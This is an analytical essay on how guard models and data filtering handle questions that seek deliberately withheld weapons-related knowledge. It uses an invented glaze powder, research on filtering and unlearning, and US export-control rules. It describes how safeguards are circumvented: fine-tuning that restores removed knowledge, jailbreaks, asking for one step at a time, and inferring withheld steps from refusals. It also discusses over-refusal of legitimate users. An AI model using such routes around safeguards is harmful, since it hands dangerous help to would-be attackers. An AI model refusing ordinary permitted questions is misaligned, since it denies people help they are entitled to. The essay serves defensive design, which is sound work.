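# Deciding when a question seeks hazardous knowledge that has been deliberately withheld

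## What is being decided, and why removing knowledge does not settle it

Withheld knowledge is technical information that the developer of a large language model has removed from the model or decided it must not give out. It is chiefly information that could help someone make a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A guard is a separate model or program that judges a question, an answer or a whole exchange before the user gets a reply. It has to identify which questions seek withheld knowledge, and this is hard because a person can assemble that knowledge from pieces, most of them harmless and public.

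An invented case shows the difficulty. Suppose potters mix a powder named corvane into their glazes. A particular treatment turns corvane into something dangerous, and a developer has withheld the treatment. Three people write to the model:

- What colour does corvane turn in the kiln?
- How do I treat corvane to get the dangerous form?
- How damp can a storeroom get before corvane starts to change?

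The kiln question is harmless, and a guard would wrongly block it only by reacting to the word "corvane". The answer to the treatment question is exactly what the developer withheld, so the guard has to block that question, even when someone puts it in a short story or translates it into Welsh.

The storeroom question is awkward because a potter with forty sacks in a shed needs the number to stay safe, but if the treatment begins with damp, the same number also helps someone start the treatment. The wording is identical in both cases, so reading it more closely won't help. The guard has to decide whether the answer is part of the withheld knowledge, and how much it would help someone who wanted the rest. Blocking a legitimate question like the potter's is a false refusal, and letting through a question that does seek withheld knowledge is a miss.

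Developers can come close to making sure the model never had the treatment, and the results are better than many people expected, but this does not settle the storeroom question.

### Three ways of withholding

Language models gain most of their abilities during pretraining, a long first stage of training on an enormous body of text. A developer can filter that text beforehand, using a keyword list or a classifier to find and remove unwanted material. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens, the words and word-pieces that a model reads. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. With token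 filtering, it handled medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging, although 1.8 billion parameters is small and medicine is a far broader target than a procedure for one powder.

A developer can also train the model on everything and try to remove the knowledge afterwards, which is called unlearning. One common method disrupts the internal representations that a model forms when it processes the unwanted subject. Unlearning avoids a second pretraining run, but its effects tend not to last. Fine-tuning, which is brief further training on chosen text, restores much of the knowledge, and Rathi and Radford write that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of it. In their test, filtering was ten times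 more robust to fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also trained the model against the unwanted subject at intervals during pretraining, again using medicine as the stand-in. A model with 1 billion parameters then needed more than twenty times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. So earlier interventions take more work to undo.

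Blocking at the point of answer leaves the knowledge in the model but aims to keep it from users. The developer can train the model to refuse, put a guard between the model and the user, or do both. A guard only works while the developer keeps the model on its own servers, because anyone who downloads the weights (the file of parameters) can run the model without one. Even on the developer's servers, users find jailbreaks (prompts that get around a safeguard), and Rathi and Radford point out that some take little effort to find.

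Developers can combine the three. Most leading laboratories do at least basic filtering, according to Rathi and Radford, and those that serve their models over the internet can add classifiers.

### Erased or only concealed

A model that lacks an answer and a model that hides one can look the same from the outside. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) treats knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or other trigger can bring it out without changing the weights, and as erased if no such trigger can.

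Dingeto then tested whether the line matched anything inside the models. The method borrows from forensic psychology, where an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto gave models multiple-choice questions and read from their internal activations which option they treated as correct, regardless of what they output. When eight models were instructed to answer contrary to what they knew, the readout still found the right option with an accuracy between 0.70 and 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 on questions the models could not answer anyway. After unlearning, the readout's accuracy fell to the level for questions the model had never been able to answer. A model trained to evade the readout can defeat it, so the method can aid an audit but is not a guarantee.

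"Erased" overstates what unlearning does. Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge. This matters a great deal for a model whose weights anyone can download, but less for a model behind a guard, because most users can only type prompts. Dingeto's test measures what knowledge prompts can bring out, so it is the right test for the decision about corvane.

The distinction also affects what happens when a guard misses a question. A model that still has the concealed knowledge will reveal it, but a model whose knowledge was erased has little to reveal and will probably guess badly. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models still answered medical questions, but a judge model rated their answers ten times less correct than those of an unfiltered model.

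### The Deep Ignorance experiments

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public test of filtering aimed at dangerous knowledge, or at least at a closer stand-in for it than medicine. It measured success with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Subject experts wrote the biology questions about harmless facts that are closely related to hazardous ones, so that researchers can test for dangerous knowledge without publishing any.

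The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to list key terms from about 24,000 biology documents, then flagged any training document that contained two or more of those terms. This flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The stricter version of the filter removed all of them. A milder version did the same for most of training, but in the final stage it used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and restored those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

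The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but their results on the biology questions depended on the format. Picking the longest answer on WMDP scores 46%, while blind guessing among four options would score 25%. So the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. In that harder version, the filtered models scored at chance. On ordinary multiple choice they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but a rival method, circuit-breaking, suppressed the knowledge more. Circuit-breaking trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a chosen subject.

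The difference between the two methods appeared when the team attacked the models by fine-tuning each one on about 300 million tokens of biology text close to the hazardous subject. This took 10,000 steps and some 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models resisted the attack throughout, whereas earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text undid circuit-breaking, but it had no such effect on the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues caution that a cleverer attack might do better than theirs, and that their models are weaker than other open models of the same size.

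Then they gave the models the missing information. They generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract, because filtering had not removed their ability to read a passage and use it. Circuit-breaking did interfere with that ability, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage.

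O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the model adds little for someone who can already find the relevant passage, because that person can read it without help. That seems right for a quiz whose answers are in the abstract. It is less reassuring to a developer when the useful sentences are scattered across a dozen papers and the person cannot tell which of them matter. People use language models to find, sort and combine text, and the experiment did not measure that kind of work.

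### What removal leaves undecided

Even if the corvane developer filters thoroughly and the model has never seen the treatment, a user can paste in a page about it and ask what the badly printed third step means. If the model can search the web, the user doesn't need to supply the page. A person or program still has to decide whether the model should help, and must now consider both the question and the material that comes with it.

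The storeroom number is a separate problem because it is in potters' handbooks, not in the text that was filtered out. A filter strict enough to remove it would also remove the handbooks, making the model useless to potters. General chemistry poses the same problem, since a capable enough model might use it to work out parts of the treatment. The *Deep Ignorance* scores cannot rule that out because WMDP measures factual recall, and the strongest models of 2026 reason far better than a 6.9-billion-parameter model does.

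Someone also has to choose what to filter. O'Brien and colleagues say they did not try to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and used an existing benchmark as their target instead. That is reasonable for a research project, but a developer has no such benchmark for corvane and has to write down what counts as the treatment before it can build a filter. One of the blocked terms in *Deep Ignorance* was "pathogen", a word found in any nursing textbook. Before anyone has asked a question, a keyword filter that drops every document containing a couple of such words has already made the same mistake as a guard that blocks the kiln question.

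Filtering also creates a new decision. O'Brien and colleagues propose that a company could train a model on filtered data, keep the removed material in a separate database, and connect the two only for users it trusts. This would restore answers for legitimate researchers, but the company would have to decide which users to trust and which questions should give the model access to the database.

Filtering is still useful because it reduces the harm when the guard misses a hazardous question, and for downloadable models it may be the best protection available. But with or without filtering, the guard has to judge whether a question seeks hazardous knowledge.

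### Two older practices that face a similar decision

For decades, governments have decided who may receive which technical information. Two American systems for doing this have detailed written rules, but they use the word "classify" to mean different things.

The first is export control, which covers information as well as goods. Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory that has to comply with the rules, describes two main regimes. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover items on the US Munitions List and related "technical data". The Commerce Department runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The EAR's term for controlled information is "technology". Telling a foreign national in the United States about controlled technology counts as an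 export, even in an oral briefing or on a site visit, and so, under ITAR, does training a foreign national to design a defence article. Information that is already public generally falls outside both regimes. The most useful feature here is that the exporter treats classification and licensing as separate steps. Classification determines which list an item belongs on, if any, and licensing determines whether a particular transfer, to a particular recipient for a particular use, needs permission and gets it. A guard that combines these steps will tend to treat every question about corvane as a question about the treatment.

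The second is secrecy classification, which officials carry out under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An authorised official may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it, if it falls within a listed category, such as weapons of mass destruction, and if the official reasonably expects its release to damage national security and can describe the damage. The level is Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how severe the expected damage is. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the information stays unclassified. Officials may not classify basic research that has no clear bearing on national security. But they may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together the items reveal a connection that none reveals alone and that connection meets the usual test. The order is still in force, and *Reforming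 the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system, describes it as the source of the classification rules. In a March 2026 notice, ISOO also applied the order to AI, barring agency staff from entering classified information into any AI system connected to the internet.

These rules are worth borrowing from because their writers had to face the problems that corvane raises, which AI developers have worked on for only a few years. The writers had to write down what they were protecting, decide what to do in doubtful cases, and deal with harmless pieces of information that become hazardous when combined.

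The borrowing has limits, because both systems deal with transfers between people and states. An exporter has to find out who the recipient is, where the information is going and why, but a guard may have only a username and two lines of text. The guard also has a few seconds to decide, compared with thirty days for a government agency that receives a doubtful item from someone without authority to classify it. Officials can classify only what the government owns, produced or controls, whereas a developer may want to withhold facts that other people discovered and published years ago.

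## Writing down what has been withheld

A guard can recognise only what someone has specified. If the corvane developer tells it to block "dangerous information about corvane", the instruction doesn't specify which facts are dangerous, so the guard may block different ones each time. Export officials have to write more exact rules, because exporters who misread them can break the law.

The Commerce Control List is the EAR's main control list, an official list of items whose export may need permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the EAR, defines the list's terms in *Part 772*. The list has ten categories, such as electronics and propulsion, and each has five groups: equipment, test and production equipment, materials, software, and technology. The technology group is the one that matters for a guard because it consists of information.

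Entries in that group mostly point to a product instead of describing the information itself. According to an older guide for exporters from the Bureau of Industry and Security, control of most technology depends on the hardware that results from it. The product's own entry often sets a performance level, such as a frequency, and does not cover products that fall below it. An exporter who wants an official ruling has to supply the relevant measurements and cannot substitute a sales brochure. The technology entry also names a stage. Development is the design work before regular manufacture, production runs from product engineering to quality assurance, and use concerns the finished product.

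A developer could improve the description "dangerous information about corvane" a good deal just by specifying the product, level and stage.

### The portion that makes the difference

A great deal of information relates to making any given product, but the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) control only part of it. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 774—General Technology and Software Notes*, the controls apply to technology "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item. The Bureau defines "required" technology as only the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions".

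The definition includes a worked example, which was still in the regulation on 11 August 2026. Suppose the list controls product X if it runs at 400 MHz or more. With production technologies A, B and C, a manufacturer can make a version that runs at no more than 399 MHz. Adding D and E allows it to reach 400 MHz or more. The manufacturer uses all five technologies to make the controlled product, but only D and E are "required". An exporter could therefore send A, B and C, which are most of the method, without sending any required technology, but could not send D even on its own without doing so.

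This rule depends on whether a piece of information accounts for the step from the uncontrolled product to the controlled one, not on the amount of information. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) gives a more realistic example, in which a company makes a switch for civil aircraft and later modifies it for a military aircraft. The technology common to both switches stays under the civil entry, and only the additional or different technology needed for the military version falls under the military entry.

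A technique can have a harmless use and still be controlled. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, required technology stays under control even when it also applies to a product with a lower level of control. If some harmless product also needs D, D is still required for X. A, B and C are not controlled because together they reach only 399 MHz. For a guard, "potters do this too" is a reason to look harder at a step, but it does not clear the step.

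"Peculiarly responsible" has no separate definition. In 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed one that would have covered anything used in developing, producing or using a controlled item, unless it met one of four exceptions. Twelve commenters objected that the definition was confusing and would dramatically widen the controls. The Bureau agreed, dropped it, and reworded the example to make clear that D and E are peculiarly responsible.

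The best remaining guidance is a note to another term, "specially designed", which also uses the phrase "peculiarly responsible". The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a garage-door opener, which sends a coded signal that makes another device act. Someone could in principle use the opener to trigger explosives, but it is not peculiarly responsible for what the controlled triggering equipment does, because that requires "a direct and proximate causal relationship that is central or special" to the controlled function. A guard that blocks every fact that could conceivably help is therefore much stricter than the export rule.

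One weakness of the rule, which a guard would also have, is that it works best with a number. If an entry covers military aircraft without naming a performance level, the controlled characteristic is being "for military use", and any technology specific to that use counts, however insignificant. A vague outcome in the specification would lengthen the list of elements in the same way.

The other weakness, which matters more for AI, is that the example assumes a manufacturer that can already reach 399 MHz and lacks only D and E. A beginner lacks all five elements and may find A the hardest. AI developers worry a lot about beginners, so the guard cannot rely only on a list of peculiarly responsible elements.

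### Six activities joined by "and"

The EAR's definition of "use" treats incomplete information very differently. It defines "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. The Bureau of Industry and Security reads the "and" literally, so where an entry controls "use" technology, information falls under it only if all six activities are present. One commenter asked for a note explaining this, and the Bureau replied that the word "and" already made it clear. In August 2026 the definition still listed the same six activities, joined by "and".

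A manual that covers installing, operating, checking, repairing and overhauling a listed machine, but not refurbishing it, is not "use" technology, because leaving out any one of the six activities is enough to take it outside an entry that just has the word "use". The exporter may still need a licence to send it, because some entries name the activities separately, with "or". If an entry names only some of the six, the Bureau of Industry and Security classifies only those under it.

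| Partial information | Under "required" | Under "use" |
|---|---|---|
| One piece, which makes the difference | Covered | Outside |
| Most of the pieces, but none that makes the difference | Outside | Outside |
| Every piece but one | Covered if it includes a piece that makes the difference | Outside |
| Every piece | Covered | Covered |

A narrow "use" rule is tolerable for machinery, because buyers need to run and mend their machines, but it is a bad model for withheld knowledge. Someone with five-sixths of a procedure may be able to work out the rest or find it elsewhere. A developer can adopt such a rule by accident. An instruction to block "complete instructions for the treatment" is an "and" rule, which applies only when all the steps are requested together, so a user can get around it by asking for one step at a time. The specification should be worded to block "any of the following".

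The export rules also have a provision that suits the potter with forty sacks. An exporter with permission to sell a product can generally also send the minimum information needed to install, operate, maintain or repair it. The Bureau of Industry and Security excludes development and production technology from that minimum, and allows "use" technology only to the extent needed for safe and efficient use. The potter could likewise be told the limit that keeps the sacks safe, but not how to speed up the change.

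### Leaving general science open

Any technical procedure rests on school chemistry and physics, which no one could sensibly withhold. ITAR, the arms export regime, therefore excludes such principles from its definition of technical data. The exclusion, as reproduced by Berkeley Lab, covers "general scientific, mathematical, or engineering principles commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities". The principles must be both general and commonly taught, because a general principle may not be widely taught and a course can teach something quite specific.

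The EAR instead bases its exclusion on how information reaches people. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* excludes information released by instruction in a catalogue course or its teaching laboratory at an academic institution, however advanced the course is.

In 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed borrowing the ITAR wording, and said it did not mean to change what the exclusion covered. Twenty-seven commenters said the change would narrow the exclusion, because the words "general" and "commonly" might bring a course with advanced or novel content under control. The Bureau agreed and went back to its old wording.

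A guard has to use something like the ITAR version, because a question typed into a chat window isn't tied to a course catalogue. The commenters' worry therefore applies to the guard too, since a graduate student's question may be legitimate even if the material is neither general nor commonly taught. One remedy is to give the guard a reference point, such as the contents of standard university textbooks, so that it does not have to judge how advanced a question feels. Whether specific information is already published is a separate test.

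The exclusion also covers principles but not every use of them. "Why do powders absorb water?" is a question about general science, but "Use what you know about powders to work out how someone would treat corvane" is a request for the treatment, even if every principle involved is in a first-year textbook. This distinction matters more as models get better at reasoning, because they may work out an answer that no textbook contains.

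### When the purpose is known

No list can include everything that might help a weapons maker, so the EAR also has catch-all controls for unlisted items. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, an exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows that it will go into making chemical or biological weapons, anywhere in the world. The rule lists the same activities as "use" and adds design, development, production and stockpiling, but it joins them with "or", so helping with any one of them is enough to require a licence.

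One of the general prohibitions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 736* goes further and bars Americans from knowingly supporting such weapons without a licence, whether through services, employment or shipping items that are otherwise outside the EAR.

These rules depend on what the exporter knows, and the Bureau of Industry and Security counts "reason to know" as knowledge, so they can apply even if the buyer has admitted nothing. The Bureau can also tell an exporter directly that it needs a licence. If the goods are already on their way when the notice arrives, the Bureau says the exporter must stop until it has the licence.

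The guard's catch-all is easy to apply when the user is open about their purpose. The colour of corvane in the kiln is harmless information, but the guard should block even that question if the user has just said they are making the dangerous form and want to know whether it is going well. As with goods in transit, it doesn't matter that the earlier messages were fine.

Most people with bad intentions will not announce them, though, and after one refusal they can start a new conversation and leave the purpose out. The catch-all therefore mainly stops careless people. It can also do harm if the guard treats the subject as evidence of the purpose, because everyone who asks about corvane, including the potters, is then a suspect again. The specification should require evidence of the purpose in the conversation beyond the mention of corvane.

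### A specification for corvane

A specification can combine these rules. Suppose the treatment has five steps. In the first three, damp starts the change, and the powder is then dried and ground. Potters already do this drying and grinding when they rescue a damp sack, and they get nothing worse than a dull glaze. The fourth and fifth steps, which no potter has any reason to carry out, produce the dangerous form.

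| Part of the specification | Entry for corvane | Export rule it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld outcome | Corvane in its dangerous form, at or above a stated strength | Product and performance level |
| Elements peculiarly responsible | Any of these: what the fourth or fifth step is, its settings, how to tell that it worked, how to correct it | "Required", with "or" in place of "and" |
| General science left open | How powders absorb water, what heat does to minerals, and similar textbook principles | ITAR's general-principles exclusion |
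| Neighbouring tasks left open | Storing sacks, rescuing damp powder, firing a glaze, cleaning up a spill, treating someone who has breathed the dust | Minimum necessary information |
| Known purpose | Any help towards the dangerous form, once the user has shown that this is the aim | Catch-all controls |

The elements need to include instructions without explanations. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses the term "build-to-print" for production information that lets a capable maker work from drawings without learning the reasoning behind the design. Similarly, a user who gets the settings for the fourth step can carry it out without understanding it. The elements should arguably also include means of access. The bureau requires the same permission for handing over a password as for handing over the technology it protects, if the person providing the password knows that this will release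 the technology without permission.

Each neighbouring task has to be listed by name, because a general permission for "ordinary pottery" would leave the guard guessing again. The Bureau dropped a proposed exclusion for information on the "basic function or purpose of an item" partly because the phrase was too vague. By contrast, its definition of "specially designed" releases screws, bolts, washers, springs and solder by name. The guard should be able to clear a potter's question about a spill just as easily.

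Two of the three questions from the start are now easy to decide. The guard lets the kiln question through because it is about firing a glaze, and blocks the treatment question because it is a request for the fourth and fifth steps.

The storeroom question also counts as open, but only because of what the example assumes about the steps. If damp determined whether the powder spoiled or became the dangerous form, the details of that change would belong among the elements, and the potter should get only a safe storage limit. An expert can settle this when writing the specification, with more time than the guard has. It would still be unresolved whether the damp limit is a keystone element, one without which the others do not yield the whole.

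### The "independently dangerous" test

Published AI policies tend to name broad subjects, such as biological or chemical weapons, and leave the detail to the system that applies them. Developers do revise these policies, as Anthropic has done with its biology rules. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) contains a one-line alternative. The study tested whether language models would help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without authority. The researchers used a model to generate 1,290 requests, and had to separate those a model might refuse because the answer was dangerous from those it refused only because they involved breaking a rule.

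A judge model checked whether a helpful response to each request would "require independently dangerous knowledge", such as knowledge of weapons, drugs, cybersecurity or fraud. The check labelled requests for later analysis and did not remove any. Across 18 model configurations, the models refused 75.4% of requests to get around a rule that did not deserve compliance, including some that raised no such danger.

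That result is a good argument for having the test. A tenant who asks how to hide a kiln from the landlord may be breaking the lease, but is not seeking withheld knowledge. If the guard blocks every question that shows any sign of wrongdoing, it will wrongly refuse questions that have nothing to do with its job.

As a specification, though, the phrase lacks detail. "Cybersecurity" includes most of what a network's defenders need to know, so the judge model has to decide where the danger begins. The word "independently" is also a problem. The setting for the fourth step is useless to someone who doesn't know the other steps, so a judge could reasonably find that it isn't dangerous on its own and allow a question about it. The guard would block that question under the corvane specification. The phrase works better as a first check that sends questions on to the detailed specification than as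 a replacement for it, though a developer can publish the phrase without revealing what has been withheld.

### The list gives away what it protects

The drawback of the corvane specification is that anyone who reads the second row learns that the fourth and fifth steps are the ones that matter, and a full version would have to describe them. That could be more useful than any other page to someone who has spent months failing to make the dangerous form.

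Export control mostly avoids writing down what it withholds because of how it defines "required". The public list can include product X and the 400 MHz threshold without including methods D and E. The manufacturer knows its own methods and can work out which ones take the product past 400 MHz. An AI developer could likewise publish only the outcome and the phrase "peculiarly responsible". But the guard then needs enough information about the treatment to recognise its parts. A guard built from a model trained without that information may not recognise a question about the fourth step, while one built from a model trained with it contains the withheld knowledge.

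Government secrecy officials have the same problem, since they have to tell staff what is secret. The Obama administration's order requires agencies that classify information to write classification guides telling staff which elements need protection, and an agency can restrict or classify the guide itself. A developer could likewise split its specification, publishing the outcome, the general science and the open tasks, and putting the elements in a restricted annex that only the guard and a few employees can read.

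The guard keeps its full precision this way, but outside experts cannot check whether the list of elements is too long. The potter who gets a refusal can't find out which line caused it, so the refusal is hard to dispute. Employees without access to the annex have to label test questions using only the public half, and they will get some of the close ones wrong. The guard must also return its verdict without quoting the annex, or a user who tricks it into explaining itself could read the list.

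Even if the annex stays secret, users can infer some of its contents from what the guard refuses. If a user asks about ten steps and gets answers to eight, the two refusals show which steps matter. The more exact the specification, the more each refusal reveals. A developer can make the boundary harder to infer by also blocking some harmless questions close to it, but then people with legitimate questions, such as potters, are wrongly refused. The developer seems unable to avoid this trade-off and can only choose how much to reveal and how many false refusals to accept.

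Another option is to store example questions without their answers, as the guard method DRAGON does, and compare each new question with them. A thief who copies the store gets no answers, but a precise question can still reveal a lot. "How long should the fourth step last?" shows that there is a fourth step and that its length matters. If the developer keeps the examples vague, such as "How do I make corvane dangerous?", they will match the treatment question well but a narrow question about timing poorly, especially if the user words it like a question about glazes. If the guard accepts looser matches to catch that one, it will start blocking questions that really are about glazes.

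## Testing whether the information is already public

Suppose the corvane developer withholds the fourth step of the treatment and then finds its temperature in an old trade journal. Keeping that temperature secret would then seem pointless. Export law's public-domain exemption generally covers information that is already published or that arises from open research. But "published" is a technical term that the two American regimes define differently, and officials have sometimes kept control over things that anyone could read or download.

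### What the law counts as published

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.7 Published* (2024) defines unclassified technology or software as published under the EAR once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". An open subscription, a public library, a conference that any interested person can attend, or a website is enough. A manuscript sent to a journal also counts as published as soon as the author submits it, provided the author intends it to become public if accepted. The same applies to drafts sent to co-authors, organisers of open conferences, and researchers doing fundamental research.

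Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), information posted online counts as published no matter how few people see it. When the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the definition of "published" in 2016, one commenter called internet posting a "loophole" because the site might be obscure and there was no minimum time online. Another warned of deliberate abuse. The Bureau still confirmed that published technology is outside the EAR. It also agreed that the definition does not address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner, and left that problem to other laws.

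The companion exemption, § 734.8, covers unpublished technology or software that comes out of fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The idea goes back to a 1985 presidential directive. A sponsor can check a paper for its own trade secrets, or briefly delay it to protect a patent, without ending the exemption. If the researchers or their employer decide to keep the results private, the EAR applies to those results again. Controlled information that a company lends to the researchers is not exempt.

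Apart from two exceptions for particular kinds of file, both exemptions depend on whether people can get the information now or will be able to soon. Neither depends on how dangerous the information is.

ITAR has a narrower version. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* compares the two regimes. Under § 120.34 of ITAR, information is in the public domain if it is published and generally accessible through one of eight routes, some of which are dated, such as second-class mailing privileges.

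| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Posting on a public website | Counts as publication | Not listed by name; other "unlimited distribution" counts after government approval |
| Talk at an open conference | Counts, with no limit on place | Counts if the conference is in the United States |
| Manuscript sent to a journal | Counts if meant for publication | No equivalent |
| Fundamental research | At any kind of organisation | At accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States |

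A company that does open research in its own laboratory can use the EAR's research exemption but not ITAR's. Universities that deal with both regimes tend to be cautious. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information*, for example, tells researchers that posting something online does not necessarily make it publicly available for export purposes.

### Whether publication needs permission first

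The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed a clause requiring anyone to get approval before releasing technical data to the public by any means, including a journal article or a website, and described this requirement as "not new". However, only one of ITAR's eight routes into the public domain mentions government approval, so a reader of the list would conclude that a book on sale in a shop is in the public domain whether or not an official has cleared it.

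Under the proposal, technical data published without approval would still count as technical data. A person who passed it on would break the rules only if they knew that nobody had approved the original release, for example because the government had told them.

Export Law Blog mocked the proposal for giving "public domain" a meaning that no other English speaker would recognise. The clause is also close to circular, because the exemption is meant to let people share public information without permission, but under the clause information becomes public only with permission. Most of what remained exempt would be material that officials had already cleared.

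Still, the State Department was responding to a real weakness. If publication alone ends control, anyone can remove controls from a missile drawing by uploading it. A commenter noted that the EAR's definition seemed to let people remove controls from technology in the same way, and the Bureau of Industry and Security did not change the rule. The Bureau also received thirty comments against the State Department's clause and set them aside because they concerned ITAR.

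The State Department has not adopted the clause. A copy of its regulations checked in February 2026 still lists the old eight routes, and the paragraph meant for the new requirement is empty. But in 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security described posting technical data without restriction, wherever foreigners can read it, as an export that needs authorisation under ITAR, so an engineer who relies on the list alone is taking a risk.

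The rules for classified information are stricter but clearer. Under the Obama administration's order, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify the same or similar information. An official may have to go on protecting a fact that is on the front page of a newspaper, because readers don't know whether the story is right, and an official who discusses it freely tells them. The order also limits when an agency can reclassify information that it has properly declassified and released. The head of the agency has to approve, and the agency must be able to recover the information without drawing undue attention to it.

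An AI developer can't approve or forbid the publication of an article in a trade journal, so it can copy little from a rule about permission. But the danger of confirming a leak also applies to AI models. If a forum post gives a temperature for the fourth step and the model gives the same one, the user learns that the post was right, which may be the only information the user was missing.

### The same code in a book and on a disk

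In February 1994 Philip Karn, an American engineer, asked the State Department for a formal ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction determination, on whether the arms export rules covered *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several encryption programs. Encryption software was then on the Munitions List. The Department answered in less than three weeks that the book was in the public domain and outside its control. According to *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the Department added that its ruling did not cover two disks that Schneier offered to readers and that apparently held the same code.

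A week later Karn asked about a disk containing the code printed in the book. The Department ruled that the disk was a defence article, the ITAR term for a controlled item. It upheld the ruling on Karn's first appeal (State Department, 1994) and second appeal (State Department, 1995).

Karn then sued. The government pointed out that Karn had said the disk was for people who wanted to put encryption into their own applications. Such people would use the code, and anyone who only wanted to read it had the book. Karn replied that there was no significant functional difference between the disk and the book. The court ruled for the government in March 1996. While Karn's appeal was pending, the government moved control of encryption software to the Commerce Department, and the appeals court sent the case back without reversing the decision.

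The Bureau of Industry and Security kept this distinction after the case. Under notes it retained in 2016, a printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the EAR, but the same code in electronic form is. Some publicly available programs are exempt if they meet further conditions.

The disk contained the same characters as the book, so treating them differently makes no sense as a way to keep the code secret. It makes more sense as a way to make the code harder to use, because someone with only the book had to type or scan many pages and find every error. How much work the disk saved depended on how good scanners were, though, and language models have since made copying from paper even easier. A rule based only on the medium can't account for such changes.

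A guard faces the same problem whenever a user asks for published material in a new form. Suppose an obscure book describes the corvane treatment in vague prose, and a user asks the model to turn the passage into a program for an electric kiln. That program is not public, even if all the facts in it are.

### Files that are ready for a machine

The Commerce Department had to consider form again when the government moved many non-automatic firearms from ITAR to the EAR. Because posting on the internet counts as publication under the EAR, files for 3D-printing guns would have left export control as soon as someone posted them. Many people objected, and in January 2020 the department added an exception for such files, § 734.7(c).

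The exception applies only to files for producing a firearm on the control list, or its frame or receiver, which is the part that American law treats as the firearm itself. The file must also be on the internet in an electronic format and ready for insertion into a machine that will make the object. Such a file stays subject to the EAR however many people have downloaded it. A court challenge held up the transfer until 2021. According to Thompson Hine's *Transfer of 3D Printed Gun Technology and Software to the EAR* (2021), an appeals court lifted the injunction that year and the State Department announced that the change was in effect.

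A few commenters had argued that control was impractical because books, magazines and videos already described firearms exhaustively. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that information on producing firearms is often widely available, and it did not control books and magazines. It treated the files differently for two reasons unrelated to secrecy: the files are functional, meaning they can cause a machine to produce the object, and people can spread them over the internet easily and without trace.

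Critics think the exception is too narrow. Everytown's *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation* repeats several states' argument that the Commerce Department has no jurisdiction over a design file that common software can make machine-ready. On risk alone, the critics have the better argument, since requiring a conversion that takes little skill protects very little. But the Bureau kept the exception narrow because of the First Amendment, and a rule that also covered files still needing conversion would have come closer to regulating what people may publish.

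How far the First Amendment protects such files is still in dispute. In 2000 a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, treated all source code as protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Krause (2026), writing for the Third Circuit, took a narrower view in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a case about a New Jersey law against giving printable-gun files to people without a manufacturer's licence. Krause held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. Whether code is covered depends on its type, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what, if anything, it communicates. The company lost because it gave too little detail about its files in its complaint, so the court did not classify any of them. It has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and New Jersey filed its opposition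 on 25 November (Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026).

Krause also draws on an older comparison useful for a guard. Courts have treated aeronautical charts as products, much like a compass, because pilots rely on them directly, but have treated a book about mushrooms as thought and expression. An answer that a user can follow without understanding it resembles a chart, and it replaces more of the user's skill than an explanation does, even when both contain the same public facts.

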